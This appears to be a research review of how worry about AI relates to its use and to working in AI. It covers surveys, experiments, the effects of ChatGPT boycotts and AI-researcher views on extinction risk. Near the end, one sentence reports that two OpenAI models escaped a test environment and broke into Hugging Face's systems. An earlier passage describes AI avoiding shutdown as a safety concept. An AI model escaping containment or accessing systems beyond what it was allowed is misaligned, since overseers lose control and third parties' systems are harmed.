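Other international studies only partly agree. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reports that worry is the dominant emotion in many advanced economies and optimism in emerging ones. But the International Social Survey Programme, which questioned people in 29 countries for its 2024 round, found the most concern in the Philippines, where people were the most uneasy about all three subjects: lost jobs, driverless cars and surgery by robots. This is hard to reconcile with Diego-Rosell's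 remark to Gault that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon", though the two surveys asked different questions.

Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026) calculate in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* that differences between the same 29 countries account for only 5% to 7% of the variation in attitudes. The rest is variation among people within each country, which comparing national averages cannot detect.

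### Women, men and worry in the United Kingdom

The most detailed analysis of worry and AI use is Stephany and Duszynski's *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (2026). It draws on a British government survey, the Public Attitudes to Data and AI Tracker, which questioned 4,225 adults in 2023 and another 4,947 in 2024. Stephany and Duszynski report that 20.9% of men and 15.5% of women used generative AI at least once a week for personal purposes. They argue that part of this gap exists because women respond more to the harm AI may do to society.

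Respondents could name particular risks from AI, so the table compares weekly personal use in 2024 by kind of worry. The data come from the study's appendix, where the overall figures are slightly lower than in the main text. The last column is estimated from the published percentages and group sizes.

| Risk named | Women who named it | Men who named it | All who named it | People who did not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
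| Harm to the climate | 18.7% | 27.8% | 23.1% | 17.0% |
| Harm to mental health | 13.9% | 33.4% | 22.2% | 17.0% |
| Loss of data privacy | 11.8% | 21.0% | 16.4% | 17.8% |
| Lost jobs | 11.9% | 18.7% | 15.0% | 19.0% |
| Disinformation | 12.4% | 16.0% | 14.4% | 18.7% |
| Loss of human agency | 10.6% | 15.9% | 13.2% | 19.2% |
| Whole sample | 14.7% | 20.4% | 17.5% | – |

Men lead women in AI use by 5.7 points in the whole sample, but by 19.5 points among people who named mental health. The gap is wider in that group because men who named mental health used AI much more than other men. Women who named it used AI almost as often as women in general, and women who worried about the climate used AI more. These figures give little support to Stephany and Duszynski's interpretation of wider gaps like this one as evidence that worry holds women back. Their interpretation fits data privacy better, since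 women who named it used AI about 3 points less than women overall, while men who named it used AI about as much as other men.

The study's largest gap, 45.7 points in the main text and 48.9 in the appendix, is between men and women who named mental health and also said they understood AI well. This group must be small. It would include only about 76 people if understanding AI well means being able to explain it in detail, as 15% of the sample said they could, and if that ability is unrelated to worry about mental health. A gap based on 76 people could easily be wrong by 20 points. It is also the largest of many gaps the researchers calculated, and the largest of many noisy figures tends to be too high. Among people who named both mental health and jobs, men led by only 6 points.

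Stephany and Duszynski then checked how well worry predicts weekly use alongside education, occupation and self-rated understanding of AI. They used random forests, which combine many decision trees. A decision tree sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have a degree, until each group contains mostly weekly users or mostly people who aren't. A random forest grows each tree on a random part of the data and combines the trees' predictions. The researchers trained separate forests for women and men in three age groups and measured how much each piece of information contributed to the predictions.

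Worry was measured as the share of four risks (mental health, climate, privacy and jobs) that a person named. Among people under 36, it was the second most useful predictor of weekly AI use for women and the fifth for men. It ranked first for both sexes from 36 to 50, and above 50 it ranked first for women and second for men. But the random forests behind these rankings were not very accurate. Given one weekly user and one other person, they gave the user the higher score between 61% and 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

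A high ranking also doesn't show whether worried people use AI more or less, because a random forest can predict equally well from either pattern. This matters because the index combines two worries that go with more use and two that go with less or about the same. The forests show that knowing which risks a woman names helps predict whether she uses AI, but not that worry makes her use it less.

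Finally, Stephany and Duszynski looked for signs that people use AI more when they become more optimistic about its effect on society. The tracker surveyed different people each year, so they matched each 2023 respondent with a 2024 respondent of the same age, gender, education and occupation. Among women aged 18 to 35, the 2024 respondent used AI more than her 2023 match in 34% of the pairs in which she was also more optimistic, and in 14% of the other pairs. For young men the figures were 38% and 22%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

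Matching of this kind does not follow the same people over time, so it can produce such a result even if nobody becomes more optimistic or starts using AI. Suppose that in both years half of a group are optimists, 40% of whom use AI, and half are pessimists, 10% of whom do, and that people from the two years are paired at random. When a pessimist from 2023 is paired with an optimist from 2024, only the second person uses AI in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of cases. The average for the other pairs is 13%. These figures are close to those for young British women. Stephany and Duszynski say that the comparison cannot identify causes.

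Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, start from the opposite assumption, that experience with ChatGPT shapes people's worries. They surveyed 1,330 US adults in May 2024 and report that experience is associated with the direction and strength of concern. A cross-sectional survey cannot distinguish this account from the British one.

In the British data, AI use is linked far more strongly to optimism than to any of the worries in the table. About 31% of optimists used AI weekly, compared with roughly 8% or 9% of everyone else. The appendix lists identical figures for optimism about society and optimism about one's own life, so the two may be a single measure, and it is unclear which kind is linked to use. Melbourne Business School found that 68% of people felt optimistic about AI and 61% felt worried, so at least 29% felt both. If optimism draws people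 to AI, many worried people will use it too.

### From intention to use

Many researchers ask people whether they intend to use AI and model what shapes that intention, often by extending the technology acceptance model. An early example, *Using artificial intelligence (AI)?* (Schwesig, Brich and colleagues, 2023), reports two online experiments with 246 and 495 people. People who viewed an application's risks and opportunities more favourably said they were more likely to use it, and their willingness differed between medicine, transport, media and psychology. As with Pew's question about concern and excitement, the correlation could have come entirely from the positive side of the measure, in this case people's views of the opportunities.

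*The Risk Paradox and Trust-Mediated Adoption of Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies that measured risk separately, covering 55 samples of healthcare workers and students, 32,829 people in all. When perceived risk was one standard deviation higher, roughly the difference between an average person and a fairly worried one, intention to use AI was 0.075 standard deviations lower on average. The 95% interval ran from −0.260 to 0.115, so the true average relationship could be moderately negative or even slightly positive. Expecting AI to perform well was clearly linked to a stronger intention to use it (0.312).

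This estimate compares people who find medical AI equally useful, which partly removes the influence of how powerful they think AI is. But it also leaves out any effect worry has by making AI seem less useful, so the true link may be stronger than −0.075.

Intention, in turn, only partly predicts use. *Generative AI Acceptance in Higher Education* (2026) pooled results from 119 studies published that year. It examined six relationships, each covered by 11 to 20 studies, and none involved perceived risk. An increase of one standard deviation in intention went with an increase of 0.52 standard deviations in use. If intention were the only influence in the model, it would account for 0.52², or about 27%, of the differences in use. The rest would depend on factors such as habit, opportunity, an employer's rules, and errors in self-reported use.

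Multiplying the two pooled estimates gives a rough idea of how little perceived risk might change use. If risk affects use only through intention, and doctors and students are similar enough to combine, the effect of each standard deviation of perceived risk is −0.075 × 0.52, or about −0.04 standard deviations of use. In a population where half the people use AI, that is about 2 percentage points less use. With the most negative value in Pham and colleagues' interval, it would be about 7 points.

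The studies behind both averages differ widely. Pham and colleagues found that more than 97% of the variation between samples in the underlying correlations reflected real differences rather than chance. In the studies of higher education, the range in which a new study's result would probably fall included zero for four of the six relationships. Usefulness, for example, predicted intention more weakly in Chinese samples (0.27) than elsewhere (0.37), while other people's opinions mattered more. A university would learn little from the pooled averages about whether worry was keeping its own staff from using AI, and would have to ask them.

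Worry may also be deterring people from AI less than it used to. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, combined 287 results from more than 119,000 people and found that reluctance to accept AI was small and decreasing. Their study looked at acceptance in general, so it does not show whether people are becoming less worried or acting less on their worries.

### Fears about performance, data and jobs

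Worries about AI as a product seem to matter more than most others. Schulte, Nussbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Risk it, if you dare*, questioned 1,450 people in three national samples about using generative AI for knowledge work. They distinguished five risks:

- Performance risk, that the tool will do the job badly, made people expect worse results and more effort, and feel worse about using AI.
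- Psychological risk, that using it will be stressful or uncomfortable, also raised expected effort and worsened people's feelings.
- Time risk, that it will waste time, raised expected effort but, oddly, went with a better opinion of AI's performance.
- Privacy risk had no significant effect on expected results, expected effort or feelings, although people rated it highly.
- Social risk, that other people will disapprove, had no significant effect on any of the three either.

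The privacy result conflicts with the idea that people avoid AI when doing so would protect them from harm. But employees may have little choice about using it. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said their job required it. Schulte and colleagues' measures could also miss some caution about privacy, since a lawyer can think a chatbot is excellent and easy to use but still not share clients' files with it.

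British answers about personal use are less clear. People who named privacy as a risk of AI were about 1 percentage point less likely to use it than others, a difference that chance could easily explain. The tracker also asked about data in general, and those answers showed larger gaps. Of those who worried that organisations do not hold data securely, 14% used AI weekly, compared with about 22% of everyone else. Of those who felt safe from cyber attacks, 30% used AI weekly, compared with about 12% of everyone else. Fear for personal data may have deterred people from using AI, but the gaps could also exist because people who were confident with computers felt safe online and took up AI early. The published figures are not enough to separate the two explanations.

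Researchers who studied worry about jobs did not measure the kind that should matter in theory, which is people's worry about their own jobs. British people who named lost jobs as a risk used AI about 4 points less than others, but they were answering a question about AI's effect on society.

The polling company YouGov did ask about this personal fear in a survey of 1,110 US citizens in late 2024. It found that 38% of workers under 30 were concerned that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, compared with 25% of older workers. Younger people also use AI more, so in a comparison that doesn't account for age, people who fear for their jobs could appear to use it more even if the fear doesn't affect their use.

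### Fears about society and human survival

In the British survey, AI use varied with the societal worry people named. Those who named disinformation used AI about 4 points less than others, while those who named mental health used it about 5 points more and those who named the climate about 6 points more. The 232 people listed in the study as believing that AI is a big risk to society used it about as often as the whole sample.

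Age could explain some of this pattern. About 27% of British adults under 45 used AI weekly, compared with about 10% of those 45 or over. If about three-quarters of the people who named mental health or the climate were under 45, compared with 45% of the whole sample, age alone would account for their high use. That is possible, but Stephany and Duszynski do not give the ages of people who named each risk. Age can also make worry appear to reduce use. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* found that older people, women and people with less education were especially likely to be more concerned than excited about AI, and in Britain older people and women used it less.

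Catastrophic worry is harder to assess. The nearest item in the British survey is "loss of human agency", and weekly use was about 6 percentage points lower among people who named it. For age alone to explain such low use, only about one in six of them could have been under 45. But loss of human agency could mean anything from AI taking control of the world to people no longer choosing their own holidays, and the survey doesn't show which of these the 1,400 people who named it had in mind.

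The results of a YouGov survey that asked directly about extinction hint at the opposite link. Overall, 36% of respondents were concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI. That group was 12% of the sample, or about 133 people, so its figure could be wrong by about ten points. Palm and colleagues also describe German research with a contrasting result, in which people who knew more about AI saw lower risks and greater benefits. But that research was about AI's risks in general, and a person can think everyday AI is safe while fearing what later systems may do.

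People who say they know a lot about AI are probably heavy users, but saying so is a weaker sign that they understand it. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of how AI works, compared with 59% of all adults. But daily users judged only 49% of a set of statements about AI correctly, barely more than the overall average of 48%.

Heavy users of AI don't necessarily fear extinction more, because the self-described experts who fear it could be the ones who have stopped using AI. YouGov asked the same 1,110 people how often they used AI, so comparing those answers with their answers about extinction would test the link directly. The comparison would have to account for how powerful people think AI is.

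## Experiments and follow-up studies: does a change in worry change behaviour?

Cross-sectional surveys cannot show whether worry changes how much people use AI, but experiments and repeated surveys of the same people can help. Experiments have shown that talks, headlines and warnings can change what people believe about AI's dangers, but none of these experiments appears to have recorded how much participants used AI afterwards.

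### Raising fear of extinction

On 11 March 2026 about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard based on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns about superintelligence, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put counterarguments to Soares for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

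*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 attendees gave before and after the event. Attendees estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if AI companies went largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%.

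The median makes the change look larger than it was, because attendees chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of another. The average rose by just 6 percentage points, and 61% of attendees chose the same range both times. The average rose most, by 12 points, among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher estimate afterwards, and two gave a lower one.

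These answers only record beliefs. Kestin and Soares did not ask whether attendees used AI or intended to change anything, and they cannot follow up with the same people because they collected no names. There was also no comparison group, and some attendees may have raised their estimates because they thought the organisers hoped they would. The attendees had chosen to come, and their median estimate beforehand was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023.

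Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 for *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They randomly assigned 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom to read five news headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to read no headlines. People who read about existential risks rated AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in one experiment and 0.25 in another. Their concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall.

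These outcomes are beliefs too. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about signing a petition for responsible AI development. Signing is an action, but someone who signs can still use a chatbot every day.

The answers may also partly reflect how powerful people think AI is, since Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each harm. The second experiment measured perceived power separately, so its public data could help show whether frightening headlines make people think AI is more powerful.

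### Warnings about AI's answers

People who trust AI to be accurate use it far more than people who don't, so a warning that lowers trust might also lower use. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, tested whether information about risk lowers trust. They randomly assigned 384 US adults to read cards about the risks of chatbots, with examples of bad answers to health questions. Another 116 saw only the standard line that AI can make mistakes. Everyone then viewed the same five scripted conversations about health.

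Those who had read the cards trusted AI less for health information, scoring 2.73 on a five-point scale compared with 3.13, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. The scale also measures intentions, such as whether people would follow a chatbot's advice or share health details with it, and these fell too. But the cards did not make people more confident about when to rely on AI.

The cards made people less comfortable with chatbots, relative to ordinary web search, for medical questions and for help living with a condition. They made no clear difference for emotional companionship, perhaps because lonely people who want someone to listen care less about factual errors. Zhou and colleagues measured all of this in the same session, so the study cannot show whether anyone later stopped asking chatbots about their health.

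A warning can also change how people respond to AI without changing what they think of it in general. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk with a chatbot instructed to change their political views. Some participants first read a short warning that developers or users can prompt chatbots to persuade people, and that chatbots may give one-sided information. The warning cut the average change in views by about half. Trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, a difference that chance could easily explain.

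The main outcome was again belief, although the first experiment also had people choose which of two non-profits would receive a $100 donation. Orchinik and Rand averaged this choice with the answers to four questions about housing policy, so the overall result does not show whether the warning changed which non-profit people chose.

Participants had to exchange at least three messages with the chatbot to finish the study, so dropping out is a crude measure of avoidance. In the first experiment, 1.2% dropped out without the warning and 0.9% with it. In the second, 7.9% of those who saw no warning dropped out after random assignment, compared with 10.3% of those who saw the general warning and 11.6% of those who were also told which way the chatbot would argue. Neither experiment gives clear evidence that the warning made people avoid the chatbot, and people can leave an online study for reasons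 unrelated to AI.

### What using AI does to worry

In a 2025 pilot, North Carolina's Department of Transportation gave about 175 employees access to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. Most had little or no experience with it. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh, 2026) surveyed them before the pilot and again in its eighth week, and analysed the answers of 124 people.

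They sorted these employees by whether their overall acceptance of Copilot had fallen. Acceptance combined how useful and easy to use people thought Copilot was, how much they trusted it and whether they intended to use it. The last column of the table combines the two groups, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Concern | Acceptance steady or higher (103 people) | Acceptance lower (21 people) | Everyone |
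| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 76% → 46% | 67% → 33% | 74% → 44% |
| Privacy and data | 56% → 23% | 57% → 19% | 56% → 23% |
| Jobs and skills | 20% → 43% | 5% → 48% | 18% → 44% |
| No concerns | 16% → 38% | 29% → 43% | 18% → 39% |

Concern about accuracy and privacy fell even among people who came to like Copilot less, although in this small group the fall in concern about accuracy was not statistically significant. Concern about jobs and skills more than doubled overall. This category includes worries about relying on AI too much and losing the ability to think critically, as well as fear of unemployment.

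These employees' concern about accuracy and privacy faded, but their intention to use Copilot barely changed, from 3.80 to 3.88 on a five-point scale. If that concern had been holding them back, one might expect them to have become keener to use it. But they also came to think Copilot less useful (3.85 to 3.62) and worried more about jobs and skills, and either change could have offset the effect of the reduced concern. The researchers asked which tasks people used Copilot for, but did not report records of how often they used it.

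The pilot had no comparison group, so it does not show that using Copilot caused these changes. Participants were also trained on data privacy and had to follow rules that kept confidential information out of Copilot, which alone could have reduced their concern about privacy. News about AI and jobs could have raised the other concern. Two-thirds of the most enthusiastic employees became less enthusiastic and 40% of the most sceptical became more positive, but some of this would be expected from noisy answers, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a more moderate one the next time.

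Using AI can also raise or lower people's opinion of how powerful it is. The transport employees who used Copilot came to see it as less useful, while participants in *Tailored to you* (2026), who talked with a chatbot over several sessions, came to see it as more competent and useful. Expectations may explain the difference, since most of the employees had high hopes for Copilot at the start, when they had hardly tried it.

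### Following the same people over time

The most promising panel, a group of people surveyed repeatedly, comes from the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, a research institute in Tübingen, Germany. Its *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage* contains six surveys of people in the United States, carried out between September 2024 and July 2025.

In *From Creepiness to Delegation*, Ehrhardt describes how researchers can use this panel to test whether changes in how useful or creepy people find their favourite AI predict how much they trust it two months later, and whether trust then predicts how many tasks they give it. The analysis compares each person with their own average, for example by checking whether someone who finds ChatGPT unusually creepy in March trusts it less than usual in May. This rules out lasting differences between people, such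 as education or an anxious temperament, as the cause of any link, but events during the study, such as the release of a better model, could still produce one.

Ehrhardt's abstract describes these tests but gives no effect sizes. A short summary of his doctoral research, the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *Nico Ehrhardt successfully defends his doctoral thesis on the use of AI* (2026), reports that trust, willingness to delegate and actual use are related but distinct. It also reports that people sometimes prefer AI to human experts even though they often see AI as riskier and less trustworthy. This fits the weak link between worry and use in other surveys, but the summary gives no figures to show how weak the link is.

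The panel is also poorly suited to detecting people who give up AI altogether because of worry. The questionnaire for the final survey, the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien's *AI Trends_Wave6*, screened out anyone who neither used AI nor was open to using it in the next few months. The sample shrank from 1,007 people to 434, and some of those lost may have been people who gave up AI out of worry and were then screened out.

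*From Prefabricated Content to Situated Generation* (2026) followed 23 museum professionals starting in 2023, of whom 19 remained in 2026. One of those who left had been among the most strongly opposed to AI, and the researchers caution that such departures may have made the group's resistance seem to fade.

Other panel studies have collected relevant data for different purposes. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) surveyed people three times over about 14 months about their attitudes to AI and how often they used it, but its aim was to explain problematic use. *The next media fueled moral technology panic* links news coverage to changes in people's feelings about ChatGPT after its launch, but not to how much they used it.

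*Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) could help test whether people who fear for their work learn to use AI to protect themselves. Its researchers surveyed and interviewed Chinese painters every year from 2021 to 2025, asking whether AI might reduce demand for artists, how often the painters used it and whether they were willing to spend time learning it. If fear leads to learning, painters who became more worried about their careers in one year should have used AI more in the next.

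### Boycotts and usage records

App and payment records avoid the errors people make when they report their own behaviour, but rarely show why anyone acted. On 28 February 2026 OpenAI announced a deal to supply AI to the US Department of War. The number of Americans uninstalling ChatGPT rose by 295% in a day, according to data from the analytics company Sensor Tower reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026).

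The 295% rise in uninstalls means there were about four times as many as the day before, which could still be a small share of users. If one user in 1,000 normally uninstalled the app each day, four in 1,000 would have done so that Saturday. The number of Americans using ChatGPT fell by 13% that day, but Lee reports that it was soon only 2% below its level a week earlier. IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) may therefore overstate the change when it describes an unprecedented exodus.

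Many of the people who left probably moved to another chatbot. DesignRush's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Pentagon Divide and Its Impact on Agency AI Strategy* recounts that OpenAI's rival Anthropic had refused to let the department use its chatbot, Claude, without restrictions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. US downloads of Claude rose by 51% on the day of OpenAI's announcement. Some of the people who switched may well have been worried about military AI, but they seem to have responded by changing companies rather than giving up AI.

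The boycott cannot explain all of Claude's growth either. Payment data in The New Consumer's *Focus on AI* (2026) show that spending on Claude began to climb around the end of 2025, two months before the deal. The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026) reports that the number of US customers paying for Claude rose by about 75% between January and June.

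QuitGPT, a campaign that urges people to delete ChatGPT, offers even weaker evidence about worry, because a person could share its supporters' objections without fearing AI. Caswell's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026) reports that supporters object to OpenAI's power, influence and ambitions. They also object to the company's politics. Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) connects the campaign with $25 million that OpenAI's president gave to a group supporting Donald Trump. The allied campaign Resist and Unsubscribe recommends QuitGPT for political reasons alone.

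The campaign's own counts do not measure cancellations. By June it claimed that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel ChatGPT. According to DesignRush, it also claimed that 2.5 million people had "taken action", which could mean anything from cancelling a subscription to sharing a post.

Even an accurate count of cancellations would have to be compared with the usual rate. Egan, Russel and colleagues (2026), in *Competition in Generative AI*, examined card payments by 174 million US consumers and found that the main AI companies keep 20% to 45% of their subscribers for a year. If people leave at a steady rate, 6% to 13% of subscribers leave each month without any boycott. People also switch between companies more often when a major new model comes out, so a wave of cancellations after a warning about AI could be due to a new model rather than the warning.

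Subscriptions cover a small part of AI use. Egan and colleagues estimate that 2.9% of US consumers paid for a major AI service in April 2026, when about half of adults used chatbots. Customers who cancel a subscription may also still use AI. Jonathan Gropper, a lawyer whose non-profit tracks AI systems, says in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) that advanced users often have several subscriptions at once.

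There are no usable public figures on whether people cancelled subscriptions or downloaded fewer AI apps after the extinction warnings of September 2026, and the card data of Egan and colleagues end in April. Even national totals for September would not separate the effect of the warnings from that of new products, prices or the start of the school year. It would be more useful to compare people who heard the warnings with similar people who did not, using records of what both groups did before and after.

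### An experiment that would answer the question

To test directly whether worry changes use, researchers could recruit adults, including people who never use AI, for a study of technology habits. They would ask participants for permission to log when they open AI apps and websites, without recording what they type. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026), in *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, have already used browsing records from US home devices to identify households that took up ChatGPT, so this kind of measurement is feasible. Researchers would also need phone logs, since many people use chatbots on their phones.

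After a month of logging, participants would answer questions about each kind of worry and about how powerful they think AI is. The researchers would then randomly assign them to one of four groups, which would receive accurate articles about:

- the risk of human extinction from AI
- the risks of giving personal data to chatbots
- AI's growing abilities, without any mention of danger
- a subject unrelated to AI.

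The articles about AI's abilities would help to separate the effect of fear from the effect of seeing AI as powerful. If the articles about extinction made AI seem just as powerful but led to less use, worry would be the more likely cause of the difference. The articles about data would test whether people respond more to a danger they can avoid by not using AI. A short survey a week later would check whether the articles had changed what they were meant to change.

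The experiment might have to be very large. The pooled studies of medical staff and students suggested, very roughly, that use falls by 2 percentage points for each standard deviation of perceived risk. If an article raised worry by 0.3 standard deviations, use would then fall by only 0.6 points. Suppose that half the participants use AI in a given week and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall of size *d* at the usual 5% significance level. Each group would need about

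*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ *d*² = 3.92 ÷ *d*²

people, or about 109,000 when *d* is 0.006. The month of earlier records would help a great deal, because people's habits are fairly stable. If use before and after the articles had a correlation of 0.9, adjusting for earlier use would multiply the required number by 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, bringing it down to about 21,000 per group. If the true effect were at the strong end of the earlier estimate, at 7 points per standard deviation, about 1,700 would be enough.

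An academic team could therefore find out whether worry has a large effect on use, but would struggle to detect a small one. A chatbot company could reach enough people to detect a small effect, but it would have data only on its own users and an obvious interest in the result.

Logging should continue for six months, because someone who deletes ChatGPT after reading an alarming article may reinstall it two weeks later. Further surveys would show whether the worry had also faded by then. The researchers would need to keep following people who gave up AI or stopped answering surveys. They would also need to log every major chatbot, so that they don't count someone who switched from ChatGPT to Claude as having quit.

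## Surveys and career records: do worried people build AI?

Many people who build AI think it could kill everyone, and some say so in public. It is much harder to tell whether worry made them more or less likely to take up the work, because most of the evidence comes from people already in the field.

### What AI researchers believe

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed authors from leading machine-learning conferences four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. About half of them answered a question about the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power. The Harvard survey was later based on this question. The median answer was 5% and the mean, as Kestin and Soares note, was 16.2%. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large figures.

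AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) asked almost the same questions of authors from two conferences, while the 2023 survey covered six publication venues. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median has been at least 5% for every version of the question in every edition with published results. AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in 2024 but had not released the results when it wrote the FAQ. The 2023 figures are old for this field because they predate AI systems that write most of a laboratory's code.

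Critics doubt that the respondents were typical. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part, objecting that some of them assumed people would eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face ignored the invitation, and suspects that such surveys attract junior researchers and people who want to be heard. Other critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

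AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its survey, and 15% responded. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. The best evidence against the critics is that respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median answer of 5%. Safety enthusiasts therefore cannot have produced the result on their own. But nobody knows how the other 85% would have answered. If 60% of them would have given an answer below 5%, the median for everyone invited would also be below 5%.

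Respondents' employers matter more for the question of who builds AI. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a separate 2019 survey, with a 20% response rate, in which respondents were more likely than non-respondents to work at universities. Companies train the most capable models, so a survey that reaches too few of their staff may misjudge how worried those staff are.

Opinion may also have shifted since 2023. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop the development of frontier AI. Some could want this because they worry about lost jobs or cyberattacks rather than extinction.

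### Why an open question gives a different answer

A University College London survey seems to contradict all this. AI researchers in more than 90 countries answered the question "What worries you most about AI?" in their own words. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, sorted 3,718 answers by topic. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, 9.9% for misuse, 8.8% for misinformation and 7.1% for jobs. Karanam concludes that most researchers are not preoccupied with the apocalypse.

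Both results can be true of the same people. Imagine a researcher who thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction and is certain that it is already spreading false news. This researcher would write 5% when asked for the probability of extinction, but "misinformation" when asked for their greatest worry. People answering the UCL question choose among the harms that come to mind unprompted, whereas the AI Impacts question describes one particular harm and requires a number even from people who never think about it.

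The figure also depends on how Karanam sorted the answers. Karanam counted "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) separately from existential risk, although someone who fears losing control of AI may well be thinking of a catastrophe. Up to 8.4% of respondents named at least one of the three. The UCL survey may also be less representative, since its response rate was 4%, according to AI Impacts.

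Someone can believe for years that AI may cause a catastrophe without acting on that belief. A worry they name unprompted is more likely to be on their mind when they get a job offer. If catastrophic worry keeps people out of AI companies, the effect should therefore show up more clearly in answers to the open question than in the probability estimates. Karanam found that about the same share of researchers named existential risk in industry as in academia, and AI Impacts found median estimates of at least 5% in both. These surveys give no sign that industry researchers fear extinction much less than academics do. But they are a weak test of whether worry keeps people from building AI, because both groups have already chosen to work on AI.

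### Familiarity with the arguments

Researchers who know the arguments about AI risk tend to worry more. Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with experience of machine learning for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and received 111 responses. The least concerned respondents were the least familiar with concepts from AI safety. Across all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as avoiding being switched off.

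Field suggests that communication about AI safety should begin by explaining such concepts. But people who already worry have more reason to read about AI safety, and safety researchers need to know the concepts for their work. A few safety researchers who score high on both worry and familiarity could account for part of the link between the two.

Field also compared how strongly three groups agreed with various statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

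| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Technical researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| We can always turn AI off if it behaves badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People in industry were 0.3 points more sceptical of catastrophe than academics, a gap that chance could easily explain. The published averages are consistent with groups of only 14 people from industry and 7 safety researchers. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of nearly two points between safety researchers and everyone else, but most of the safety researchers came from a single Cambridge fellowship for people who work on AI safety.

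Field found two clusters of beliefs. One group sees AI as a tool that humans can control, while the other expects advanced AI to develop drives of its own. The second group was more likely to work in safety research and less likely to work in engineering. Among people already working in AI, then, worry about catastrophe seems to go with safety work rather than capabilities work. The survey cannot show whether the worry came before the job.

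### The letter of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing frontier laboratories published a joint statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that competition kept any one company or country from slowing down. They asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reprints the full text.

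The letter did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to slow down later if necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Many were probably reacting to a recent incident in which two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

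The signers included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. A copy of the list made on the first day by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatures. By 2 August there were 1,324, according to Willison (2026). To put such numbers in proportion, thezvi quotes a comparison of the signatures with the number of people on LinkedIn who gave each company as their employer:

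| Company | Signatures, 28 July | Staff on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
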